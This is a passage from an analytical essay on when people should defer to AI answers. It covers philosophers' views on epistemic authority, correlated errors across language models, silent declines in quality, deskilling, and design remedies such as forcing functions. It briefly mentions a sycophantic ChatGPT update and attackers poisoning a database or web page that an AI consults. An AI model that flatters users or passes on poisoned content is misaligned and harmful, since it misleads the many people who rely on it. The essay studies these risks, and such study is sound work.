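Take a user who solves 46% of the puzzles alone, as the unaided group did, and who believes that the chatbot solves 95%. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the chatbot is no more likely to fail on the puzzles she fails than on the others. In 1,000 puzzles, she should expect the chatbot to be right and herself wrong on 513 (0.95 × 0.54 × 1,000), and the reverse on 23 (0.05 × 0.46 × 1,000). When their answers differ, the odds therefore favour the chatbot's answer over hers by about 22 to 1. If *p* is her accuracy and *q* the chatbot's:

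- odds in favour of the AI's answer = *q*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *q*)

The odds favour the AI whenever *q* is greater than *p*. At the chatbot's true accuracy of 50%, they are still about 1.2 to 1, so someone who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and nothing else about the puzzle, would have had a slight reason to prefer its answer to her own. The participants with pay and feedback solved 64% alone, so for them the true odds were about 1.8 to 1 against the chatbot. A participant in that group who still believed the chatbot was 95% accurate would have put the odds at nearly 11 to 1 in its favour.

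These odds don't depend much on whether her errors and the chatbot's are independent. The chatbot solves 490 more puzzles than she does, however their errors overlap. If all 50 of its errors were on puzzles she could solve, it would be right and she wrong on 540 puzzles, so the odds would still be about 11 to 1 in its favour. If its errors tended to fall on puzzles she also fails, the odds would be higher than 22 to 1.

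The same belief would justify much of the participants' extra confidence. They opened the chat on about 54% of puzzles. If they were 95% sure of those answers and as sure of the rest as the unaided group was, their average confidence should have been about 81 out of 100, but it was 77. Their confidence was too high given the chatbot's actual accuracy, though it may have been reasonable given the accuracy they expected.

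### Tempting errors and cheap checks

Shaw and Nave decided at random when the chatbot would be wrong, so when it failed did not depend on when the participants did. But its wrong answers were always the tempting ones, which most people give when they fail. This overlap affects what a user can learn when the chatbot agrees with her.

Suppose a participant thinks the short athletes won 20 medals, and the chatbot also answers 20. She would normally take this as confirmation, because two separate mistakes seldom produce the same number. But if every mistake produces the tempting answer, she and a chatbot that is 95% accurate will agree on 437 right answers and 27 wrong ones in 1,000 puzzles, so their shared answer is right 94% of the time. With a chatbot that is 50% accurate, they will agree on 230 right answers and 270 wrong ones. Their shared answer is then right 46% of the time, no more often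 than her own answers, so checking her intuition with this chatbot could reassure her without telling her anything new.

She could have caught the chatbot's mistake by adding up the medals. If the short members won 20, the tall ones won 60, and the team would have 80 rather than 60. Once she notices this, her average score of 46% is irrelevant. She should reject the chatbot's answer even if she believes it is right 95% of the time, because she is even less likely to be wrong about 20 plus 60. Feeling sure is not enough, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Even when the odds justify following an unchecked answer, she should still check it if that takes only seconds.

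### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons once she has found someone more reliable. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority's judgment should replace, or pre-empt, those reasons. Lackey (2018) quotes his argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before criticizing it. Raz considers someone who forms her own view and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She is wrong as often as the authority in cases where she ends up agreeing with it, but where she still disagrees, she is wrong as often as she was before, which is more often than the authority. He concludes that she can match the authority's reliability only by letting its judgment replace hers every time.

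Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief, and she supports it with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). People who override a good AI at random lose accuracy in the same way.

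*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) argues that people should let another's belief replace their own reasons when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, though trust between people adds something that a navigation system lacks. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's book of that name, explains a further condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, people would have had just as much reason to believe that instead. A user who treats the chatbot as an authority therefore has as much reason to enter 20 medals if it gives 20 as to enter 15 if it gives 15. Shaw and Nave's participants came fairly close to this, since they followed most of the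 wrong answers they read as well as most of the right ones.

Grundmann gives a stronger argument for replacement in *Preemptive Authority*. Sara, a pupil, learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. If she weighs his view against her everyday experience of simultaneity, she counts evidence he has already considered, and probably interprets it worse than he did. Grundmann concludes that she should set her own reasons aside, but only if she has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that he is relying on considerations outside physics, or that the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer.

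Under the first of these conditions, the doctor who counted a blood test twice should replace her own reading of the test with the AI's, but keep the result of her physical examination, which the AI had not seen. This gives the correct odds of disease, 3 to 4.

### Weighing the authority's answer

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with our other evidence, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. She objects to letting an expert's word replace that evidence. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and says such advice can make a patient stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey responds that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, which she was supposed to have set aside. Lackey also points out that someone who has ignored all other evidence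 for years has nothing to fall back on if she comes to reject the authority.

Grundmann answers that the reasons a layperson has set aside can still make an expert's advice feel absurd, but this feeling does not entitle her to reject it. Even when a calculator shows 2 + 2 = 5, she needs grounds from outside the subject to reject the answer, such as knowing that other experts disagree. This is hard to believe about simple sums, but it is easier to accept in practice because he ties expertise to a method. An astronomer may be far better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it is in the sky. Similarly, a chatbot may be far better than its user at solving puzzles but no better at adding 20 and 60.

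In response to Raz's argument about track records, Lackey proposes following an authority except when one is certain that it is wrong, which she thinks would do better than always following it. Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available, and on that assumption he is right, so his argument fits a user who cannot tell which answers are wrong. Lackey's policy does better only if the user is right more often than the AI when they disagree and the user feels certain. If the AI is 95% accurate, a user who has checked the arithmetic can meet that condition, but a user with only a strong hunch usually can't.

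Both sides agree that the doctor may use her own examination and that a novice should usually follow a reliable expert. *Expertise and Authority*, a 2019 reply to Lackey, defends a hybrid view on which we should treat experts as authorities in some conditions and as advisers in others. The two sides still disagree about whether a user should give any weight to her own reading of evidence that the expert has also seen. Grundmann has the stronger argument when the user reads that evidence badly.

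### Whether an AI can be an authority

This debate was about people and institutions, and philosophers have only recently applied it to AI in detail. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems could qualify as authorities, but that users should weigh their answers rather than let them replace all other reasons. In practice, this is closer to Raz's view than it sounds, because users still defer by default. They reconsider if the question falls outside the system's validated area, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable expert or AI gives a conflicting answer, or if they have reasons that the system's answer plausibly does not account for.

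Lange thinks few current systems qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to notice when they fail. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. He worries that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can alert people to a human expert's mistake. That is true of a system that only prints a diagnosis, but less true of a chatbot such as GPT-4.5, which often conceded when it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough.

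Others deny that AI can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and disputes the view that people are obliged to rely on them when they are highly accurate. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. He is replying to Hauswald, who thinks AI can be an authority in a functional sense. Hauswald's view, as summarized in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), is that people know less than the AI, can't see how it reaches its answers and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities.

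It is reasonable to believe a thermometer, even though nobody can hold it accountable any more than they can an AI. So it can also be reasonable to believe an AI's answer, even if the AI doesn't deserve to be called an authority. Accountability matters more when someone has to answer for a mistake.

### Being right and being sensitive to error

Two students could ask a chatbot about the medals and both enter its correct answer, 15, with only one of them checking that 15 and 45 add up to 60. If the chatbot had said 20, that student would have caught the error because the total would have been 80, while the other would have entered 20.

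A test can't show which of these students check the chatbot's answers if those answers are always right. To find out, an employer or teacher has to see what the students do when the chatbot is wrong.

The second student is not just lucky, however, because if the team had won 80 medals instead of 60, a good chatbot would have answered 20, and she would have been right again. Her answers change with the facts as long as the chatbot's do. She has no protection if the chatbot fails, but if Zagzebski is right about content-independence, she can be rational without it.

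Imagine a user who has followed a flawless system for a year. One night, the company secretly replaces it with a system that looks and sounds the same but is right half the time. The next day she follows it as before, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Her evidence has not changed, so if it was reasonable to follow the system before the replacement, it was still reasonable the day after. The new system is what Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, calls a false authority, one that people wrongly believe can help them find the truth.

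Shaw and Nave put their participants in a similar position by giving them a chatbot that was secretly unreliable. When a user's accuracy falls with the AI's, that alone doesn't show that she reasoned badly. Someone with excellent reasons to trust the AI would lose as much accuracy as someone who trusted it without considering whether to.

The two would differ over a longer period if only one of them sometimes checked. Catching a single error would prove that the system was no longer flawless. If the user checks one answer in 20, chosen at random, and always spots an error when she checks, the first error she catches will on average be the system's twentieth, however often it fails. That takes about 40 answers if the system is wrong half the time and about 2,000 if it is wrong once in 100. She may have no particular reason to check today's answer, but if she never checks any, her trust rests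 on increasingly old evidence.

### What a check costs, and who pays

Checking an answer is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

- chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check corrects the error × harm from the error > cost of the check

Participants whom Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for each right answer had little reason to check the chatbot's answers if they trusted it and cared only about the money. Suppose one of them could check an answer in 15 seconds and would always correct an error. If she believed the chatbot was right 95% of the time, she would expect to earn one extra cent per check, or $2.40 an hour. The chatbot was actually right 50% of the time, so a check was worth ten cents on average, or $24 an hour. But many people also want to be right for its own sake.

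An expensive check can still be worthwhile if the error would do enough harm. If a pharmacist's time costs $60 an hour, and an AI's claim that two drugs are safe together has a 1% chance of being wrong, an hour's check that is sure to catch the error is worth the money when the harm would exceed $6,000, as it easily could with a dangerous drug interaction. Spending an hour checking a film recommendation would be a waste because a bad one does little harm.

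The person who decides whether to check the AI's answer is often not the one who would suffer from a mistake. A student who copies a wrong answer loses her own marks, but when a reviewer saves a few minutes by approving a default judgment without opening the case file, an absent defendant may be ordered to pay money he doesn't owe. Skipping the check can look sensible if the reviewer counts only her own time, even though the defendant stands to lose far more than she gains.

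Lackey describes a cancer specialist, Matilda, who has not seen her patient's test results. A competent colleague, Nancy, has told her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis is correct, but argues that she still should not flatly assert it to the patient, because she couldn't answer his questions about it. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without looking at the scans is in much the same position, except that Matilda's hospital can hold Nancy responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.

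## Why dependence on one source of answers is a structural weakness

Each of a thousand users may be right to follow the same reliable AI, but they will then all make its mistakes together. This is presumably what Shaw and Nave mean by a structural vulnerability. They use the phrase to describe their usage graph without spelling out the argument, and later treat the problem as "a design and education challenge". A weakness is structural if it comes from how people and AI systems are connected, so that it would remain even if every user behaved sensibly. The case for one has four premises:

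1. People who rely on an AI repeat many of its errors.
2. Many people rely on the same few AI systems.
3. Users often can't tell when a system has got worse.
4. People who rely on AI may lose the skill to do without it.

If people repeat the errors of a few shared systems, many of them will be wrong at the same time. If they also can't see the errors, or can no longer do the work themselves, they will stay wrong for longer.

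There is strong evidence that people repeat an AI's errors. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study followed about 80% of the wrong answers they read, and ChatBench's workers were right on only 38% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong. People also repeat an AI's right answers, and a good AI gives far more of those, so its users usually do better on average than they would alone. But an average doesn't show whether people make their remaining errors separately or all at once.

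### A thousand voters and one AI

Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a bridge can carry heavier trains. Each is right 60% of the time on questions like this, and their errors are independent. On average, about 601 will be right, and the number will seldom differ from that by more than 30 or so. The majority will be wrong less than once in ten billion questions. Now suppose they all follow one AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person is right much more often than before, but all 1,001 are wrong on the same tenth of questions.

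Which group does better depends on how people use the answers. If each person is choosing a medicine for herself, the group using the AI does better, because on average 100 people end up with the wrong one instead of 400. If they are voting, or if some of them are supposed to catch the others' mistakes, the independent group does far better.

The AI can decide the vote even if most people ignore it. Suppose 250 voters follow it and the other 751 judge for themselves. When the AI is wrong, only about 451 of those 751 will be right, which is 50 short of a majority. So even if only a quarter of the voters follow the AI, the majority will be wrong almost every time the AI is wrong.

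But real people are not independent. They go to similar schools, read the same news and fall for the same tricks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites earlier research in which the errors of human forecasters typically had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that errors rise and fall together exactly. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a group is worth, where *n* is its size and *ρ* the average correlation between its members' errors:

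- effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.1, a majority of the 1,001 voters is about as reliable as a majority of ten independent ones. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only about three times in four, so even when people decide by vote, they would do better to follow the AI. The example with independent voters shows how valuable independence is, but it exaggerates how independent people were before they relied on AI.

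### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

In spring 2025, 500 million people a week used the same system, ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Others use Claude, Gemini or one of many smaller systems, which would keep people's answers somewhat independent if those systems made different mistakes.

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop planted everywhere, which one disease can destroy. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that an algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgments would. If two hospitals use the same algorithm to rank job applicants and it ranks a good nurse too low, both will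 overlook her, whereas an independent second ranking might have found her.

Using different AI models would not fully solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

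Better models can make fewer errors, but copies of the same model can share a larger proportion of those that remain. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models infer what their teammates in a game were thinking. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three copies of the model would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. The researchers found a milder version of the same pattern in human judgments.

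The formula for the voters also applies to groups of AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses it for a panel of nine different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses it for copies of one model that bet against each other on forecasts. Ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The table includes ten human forecasters for comparison.

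| Group | Error correlation | Number of independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people, from the range that Spiro cites | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 |
| Nine different models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten copies of one model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three companies' models, Spiro | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. He measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they had only their uncertainty in common. The human range also comes from research on other questions.

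A user might hope to catch an AI's errors by asking a second AI. Suppose each accepts 10% of the false claims that she shows it. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. If *p* is the error rate of each AI and *ρ* the correlation between their errors:

- share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

At a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2% of the false claims, and at 0.26, 3.3%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the first correlation for pairs of models from the same family and the second for pairs from different families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. In their tests, choosing a model from another family hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted (8.9% instead of 9.8%), and by a second method it slightly increased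 the number. Models differed so much in accuracy that a user would gain more by picking an accurate second model than by picking an unrelated one. Asking a second AI is still worthwhile, because at a correlation of 0.26 the two would disagree on two thirds of the false claims that the first accepted, which would alert the user to check.

Consulting more AI models can't correct an error that they all make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about twice as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Someone choosing among the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8% on these problems, however well she chose. But 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a problem that every model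 got wrong.

It is hard to say how much agreement among models is too much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had ranked them at random. But 20 employers with perfect judgment would all have interviewed the same quarter and rejected everyone else, so rejection by every employer doesn't prove that the models shared an error. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because employers still hire about as many people and those who get offers have more to choose from.

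Jo argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the result depends on what researchers think independent models would look like, and on which models and questions they include. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a group of weaker models deviated in nearly the same way across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. These correlations are for deviations in responses rather than wrong answers, so they don't refute Kim and colleagues, but they do suggest that some pairs of strong systems remain quite different.

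There is less evidence that people's own judgments have become more alike. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but he could not detect a shift beyond what he would expect from people learning more about the right answer. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions.

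### Changes that users cannot see

An AI system can become less accurate for all its users at once. Its developer may change it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that took about a day to roll out and another to withdraw. An unchanged system can also become outdated, for example when a new law makes last year's correct answer wrong. If an AI searches the web, one slanted page can influence the answers of thousands of people who have never visited it. If an attacker alters a database of drug doses that an AI consults, everyone who asks about those drugs may get the wrong dose. In all these cases, the AI may still answer as fluently as before.

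Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the tool did before answering, because long waits had made it seem frozen. It told users about this change. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool forgetful and repetitive. Engineers had meant to delete the tool's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the software kept deleting it at every later step. On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to write shorter messages, which made its code worse.

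The faulty code had passed human and automated review and the company's tests. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the tool nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked random. Anthropic reversed the last change on April 20.

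This case is also the best objection to the premise, because users noticed the decline before the company could confirm it. Anthropic says their reports and examples allowed it to find the faults. But programmers can notice a decline more easily than most users, since bad code often fails when they run it. Someone who asks about a contract or a rash gets no such signal, and few people can spot an error just by reading the answer.

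Smaller declines are almost impossible for one person to detect. Suppose an AI that was right 90% of the time is now right 87% of the time. A user would have to check about 1,800 answers from before the change and 1,800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. A company or an independent tester could do this in an afternoon using questions with known answers, provided they resemble the questions people ask. Anthropic's usual tests had shown no harm from the instruction to write shorter messages, and it found a 3% drop on one test only after running a broader set.

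### Whether unaided skill fades

When an AI fails, people can fall back on their own ability only if they still have it. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations performed without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from about 28% to about 22%. Relying on the AI may have made doctors less attentive without it, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may also have contributed.

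*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. Less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after, but the difference between the before and after figures disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. Some of the doctors who found the fewest growths did few examinations in the last phase.

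The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the range of plausible effects includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish result. All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so less experienced doctors could also have lost some skill from using the AI while gaining as much from practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

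Randomized experiments can separate the effect of AI from these other changes, although most have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that had the solutions already loaded. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

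Some of that difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance.

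In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they lost access to it. A version that guided students instead of solving the problems for them reduced the harm.

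These experiments show that people can learn less, or try less hard, after an AI has given them answers. They don't show that an experienced doctor or accountant loses a skill she has used for years. Testing for that would take an experiment lasting months or longer, with regular tests of unaided work.

AI can also improve people's unaided skill. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans at a Chinese hospital. Novices who had AI assistance during training later made more accurate diagnoses, whether or not they still had it. In the second experiment, AI help on earlier cases improved novices' unaided diagnoses of later ones and reduced the errors they shared. But in the first, novices who had the AI during training shared more errors than those who had it only while diagnosing. Training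 with AI could therefore make each person more accurate while making their errors more alike.

The novices had to interpret scans themselves, and the AI's predictions and highlighted features showed them what to look for. Liu and colleagues' participants could get a finished solution by typing one word. This difference may explain why the novices learned from the AI and Liu and colleagues' participants didn't, although the two sets of experiments also differed in subject, participants and length. Loss of skill is therefore a risk of some ways of using AI, and we shouldn't treat it as inevitable when arguing that dependence is a structural weakness.

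### Books, doctors and calculators

People depended on shared sources long before AI. A misprint in a textbook misleads every class that uses it, and doctors who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistake. Few people can do long division as reliably as a calculator, but hardly anyone considers this a serious weakness.

A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, its developer can change it overnight, and its users seldom see one another's answers. A calculator, by contrast, performs a small set of operations that its maker can test thoroughly, and it normally works the same way from year to year. A textbook covers more than a calculator, but its errors stay on the page, where any reader can find them and the publisher can issue a correction. Doctors change their views at different times, and a patient can ask a second doctor for a separate examination. Search engines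 share some of the chatbot's features, but they usually leave the user to choose among sources, whereas a chatbot can give her one finished answer with reasons to believe it.

People can also switch to another system. Fortune (2026) reported that many ChatGPT users moved to Claude after the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its technology. Changing chatbots is evidently easy, but these users switched to support the company, so their choice is little evidence of whether they could detect a decline in accuracy. Switching helps when a system goes offline or the news reports a fault, but not when nobody has noticed the fault or the new system makes the same mistake.

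When many people use one system, its faults can also be easier to correct. Anthropic could fix a fault in Claude Code for everyone with a single release, whereas a misconception that doctors learned in medical school may take decades to die out. But Anthropic first had to find the fault, which required users who could still recognize bad code.

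## Ways to help people catch AI errors

A remedy can make people reject more of an AI's wrong answers just by making them reject more answers overall. Suppose a warning beside a chatbot makes a student ten percentage points more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 answers she rejects one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. A good remedy improves discrimination, meaning that people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Pay and feedback improved discrimination in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and feedback helped Jones and colleagues' students learn which chatbot to believe. But feedback requires knowing the right answer, so most remedies change what people see of the AI's work or when they see it.

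### Answering before the AI does

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that doesn't require people to tell good AI advice from bad. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They simulated the procedure by combining the AI's answer to each case with the answers of pairs of people who had worked without it. The procedure was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

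The procedure scored 10.4 points higher than people with AI advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, not because the procedure caught more of the AI's errors.

When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a difference of 14 points. Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. The tiebreakers were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often, and it was right in about 62% of the disagreements. On these averages, always taking the AI's answer would have worked about as well as the tiebreaker procedure, although the procedure beat the AI in some of the datasets.

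In effect, the procedure is a majority vote of two people and the AI, and it overturns the AI's answer only when both people reject it. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the vote on a yes-or-no question beats the AI alone when:

- (*p* / (1 − *p*))² > *q* / (1 − *q*)

Two people who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time. With a more accurate AI, they would overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

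The procedure also takes more labor, because it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could keep its best diagnosticians for this tiebreaker role. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice, but about one point worse with a tiebreaker from their own third.

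One person can instead answer first, see the AI's answer and then decide, which is cheaper but gives her an answer to defend. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people did this with visual puzzles in which they chose a missing panel. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, although they knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. Every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

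A chatbot can also ask for the user's own view before it writes for them. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group's chatbot coached them from the start but wrote text only after they had stated a position and an argument for it. All participants then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without using AI. Compared with people whose chatbot would write for them immediately, this group spent longer on the essay and less time on the passages, and their total time was not significantly different. For the time they spent, they judged the passages more accurately than any other group.

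Su and colleagues tested whether the delay alone explained this by recruiting another group, whose chatbot began writing after the same delay regardless of what they had written. This group identified errors about as accurately but took longer, so thinking first seems to have made people faster at checking AI text but not clearly more accurate. The passages they checked came from a separate task, so the result doesn't show whether people noticed errors in what the chatbot told them while they were writing.

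### Making people stop and think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people receiving AI advice. The study analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, while others had to do something first, such as wait or make their own choice.

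When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, and people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time. The share who found the right ingredient was much higher with a forcing function (27%, up from 8%), but people with no AI found it in 49% of the same cases.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without forcing functions and 57% with them. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing functions improved discrimination, because people gave up a much larger share of the wrong suggestions than of the right ones. But right suggestions were three times as common, so the losses almost cancelled the gains. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, forcing functions would have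 lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in this research, in which the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often those users find frustrating or cumbersome. Forcing functions may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, they helped more of the people who enjoy effortful thinking get both the ingredient and its replacement right (11%, up from 2%). Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

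Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Friction may work better if it appears only when people are likely to rely on the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers made users pause over the AI's advice when their trust in it was high, which reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. When trust was low, they displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds to make the AI look more careful, but this didn't help.

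### Explanations that people can check

Many designers hope that people will spot an AI's mistakes if they can see its reasons. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people check an answer if the benefit is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people supported this, and explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A student can add up a medal count in seconds, but she may take longer to follow a page of algebra than to solve the puzzle herself.

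Most explanations from language models are fairly hard to check, like a page of algebra. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that clickable sources also supported reliance on right answers. Such sources therefore come closer than explanations to helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and they give people something to check besides the AI's own words.

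People may also read an explanation less critically when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions when it gave written reasons. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

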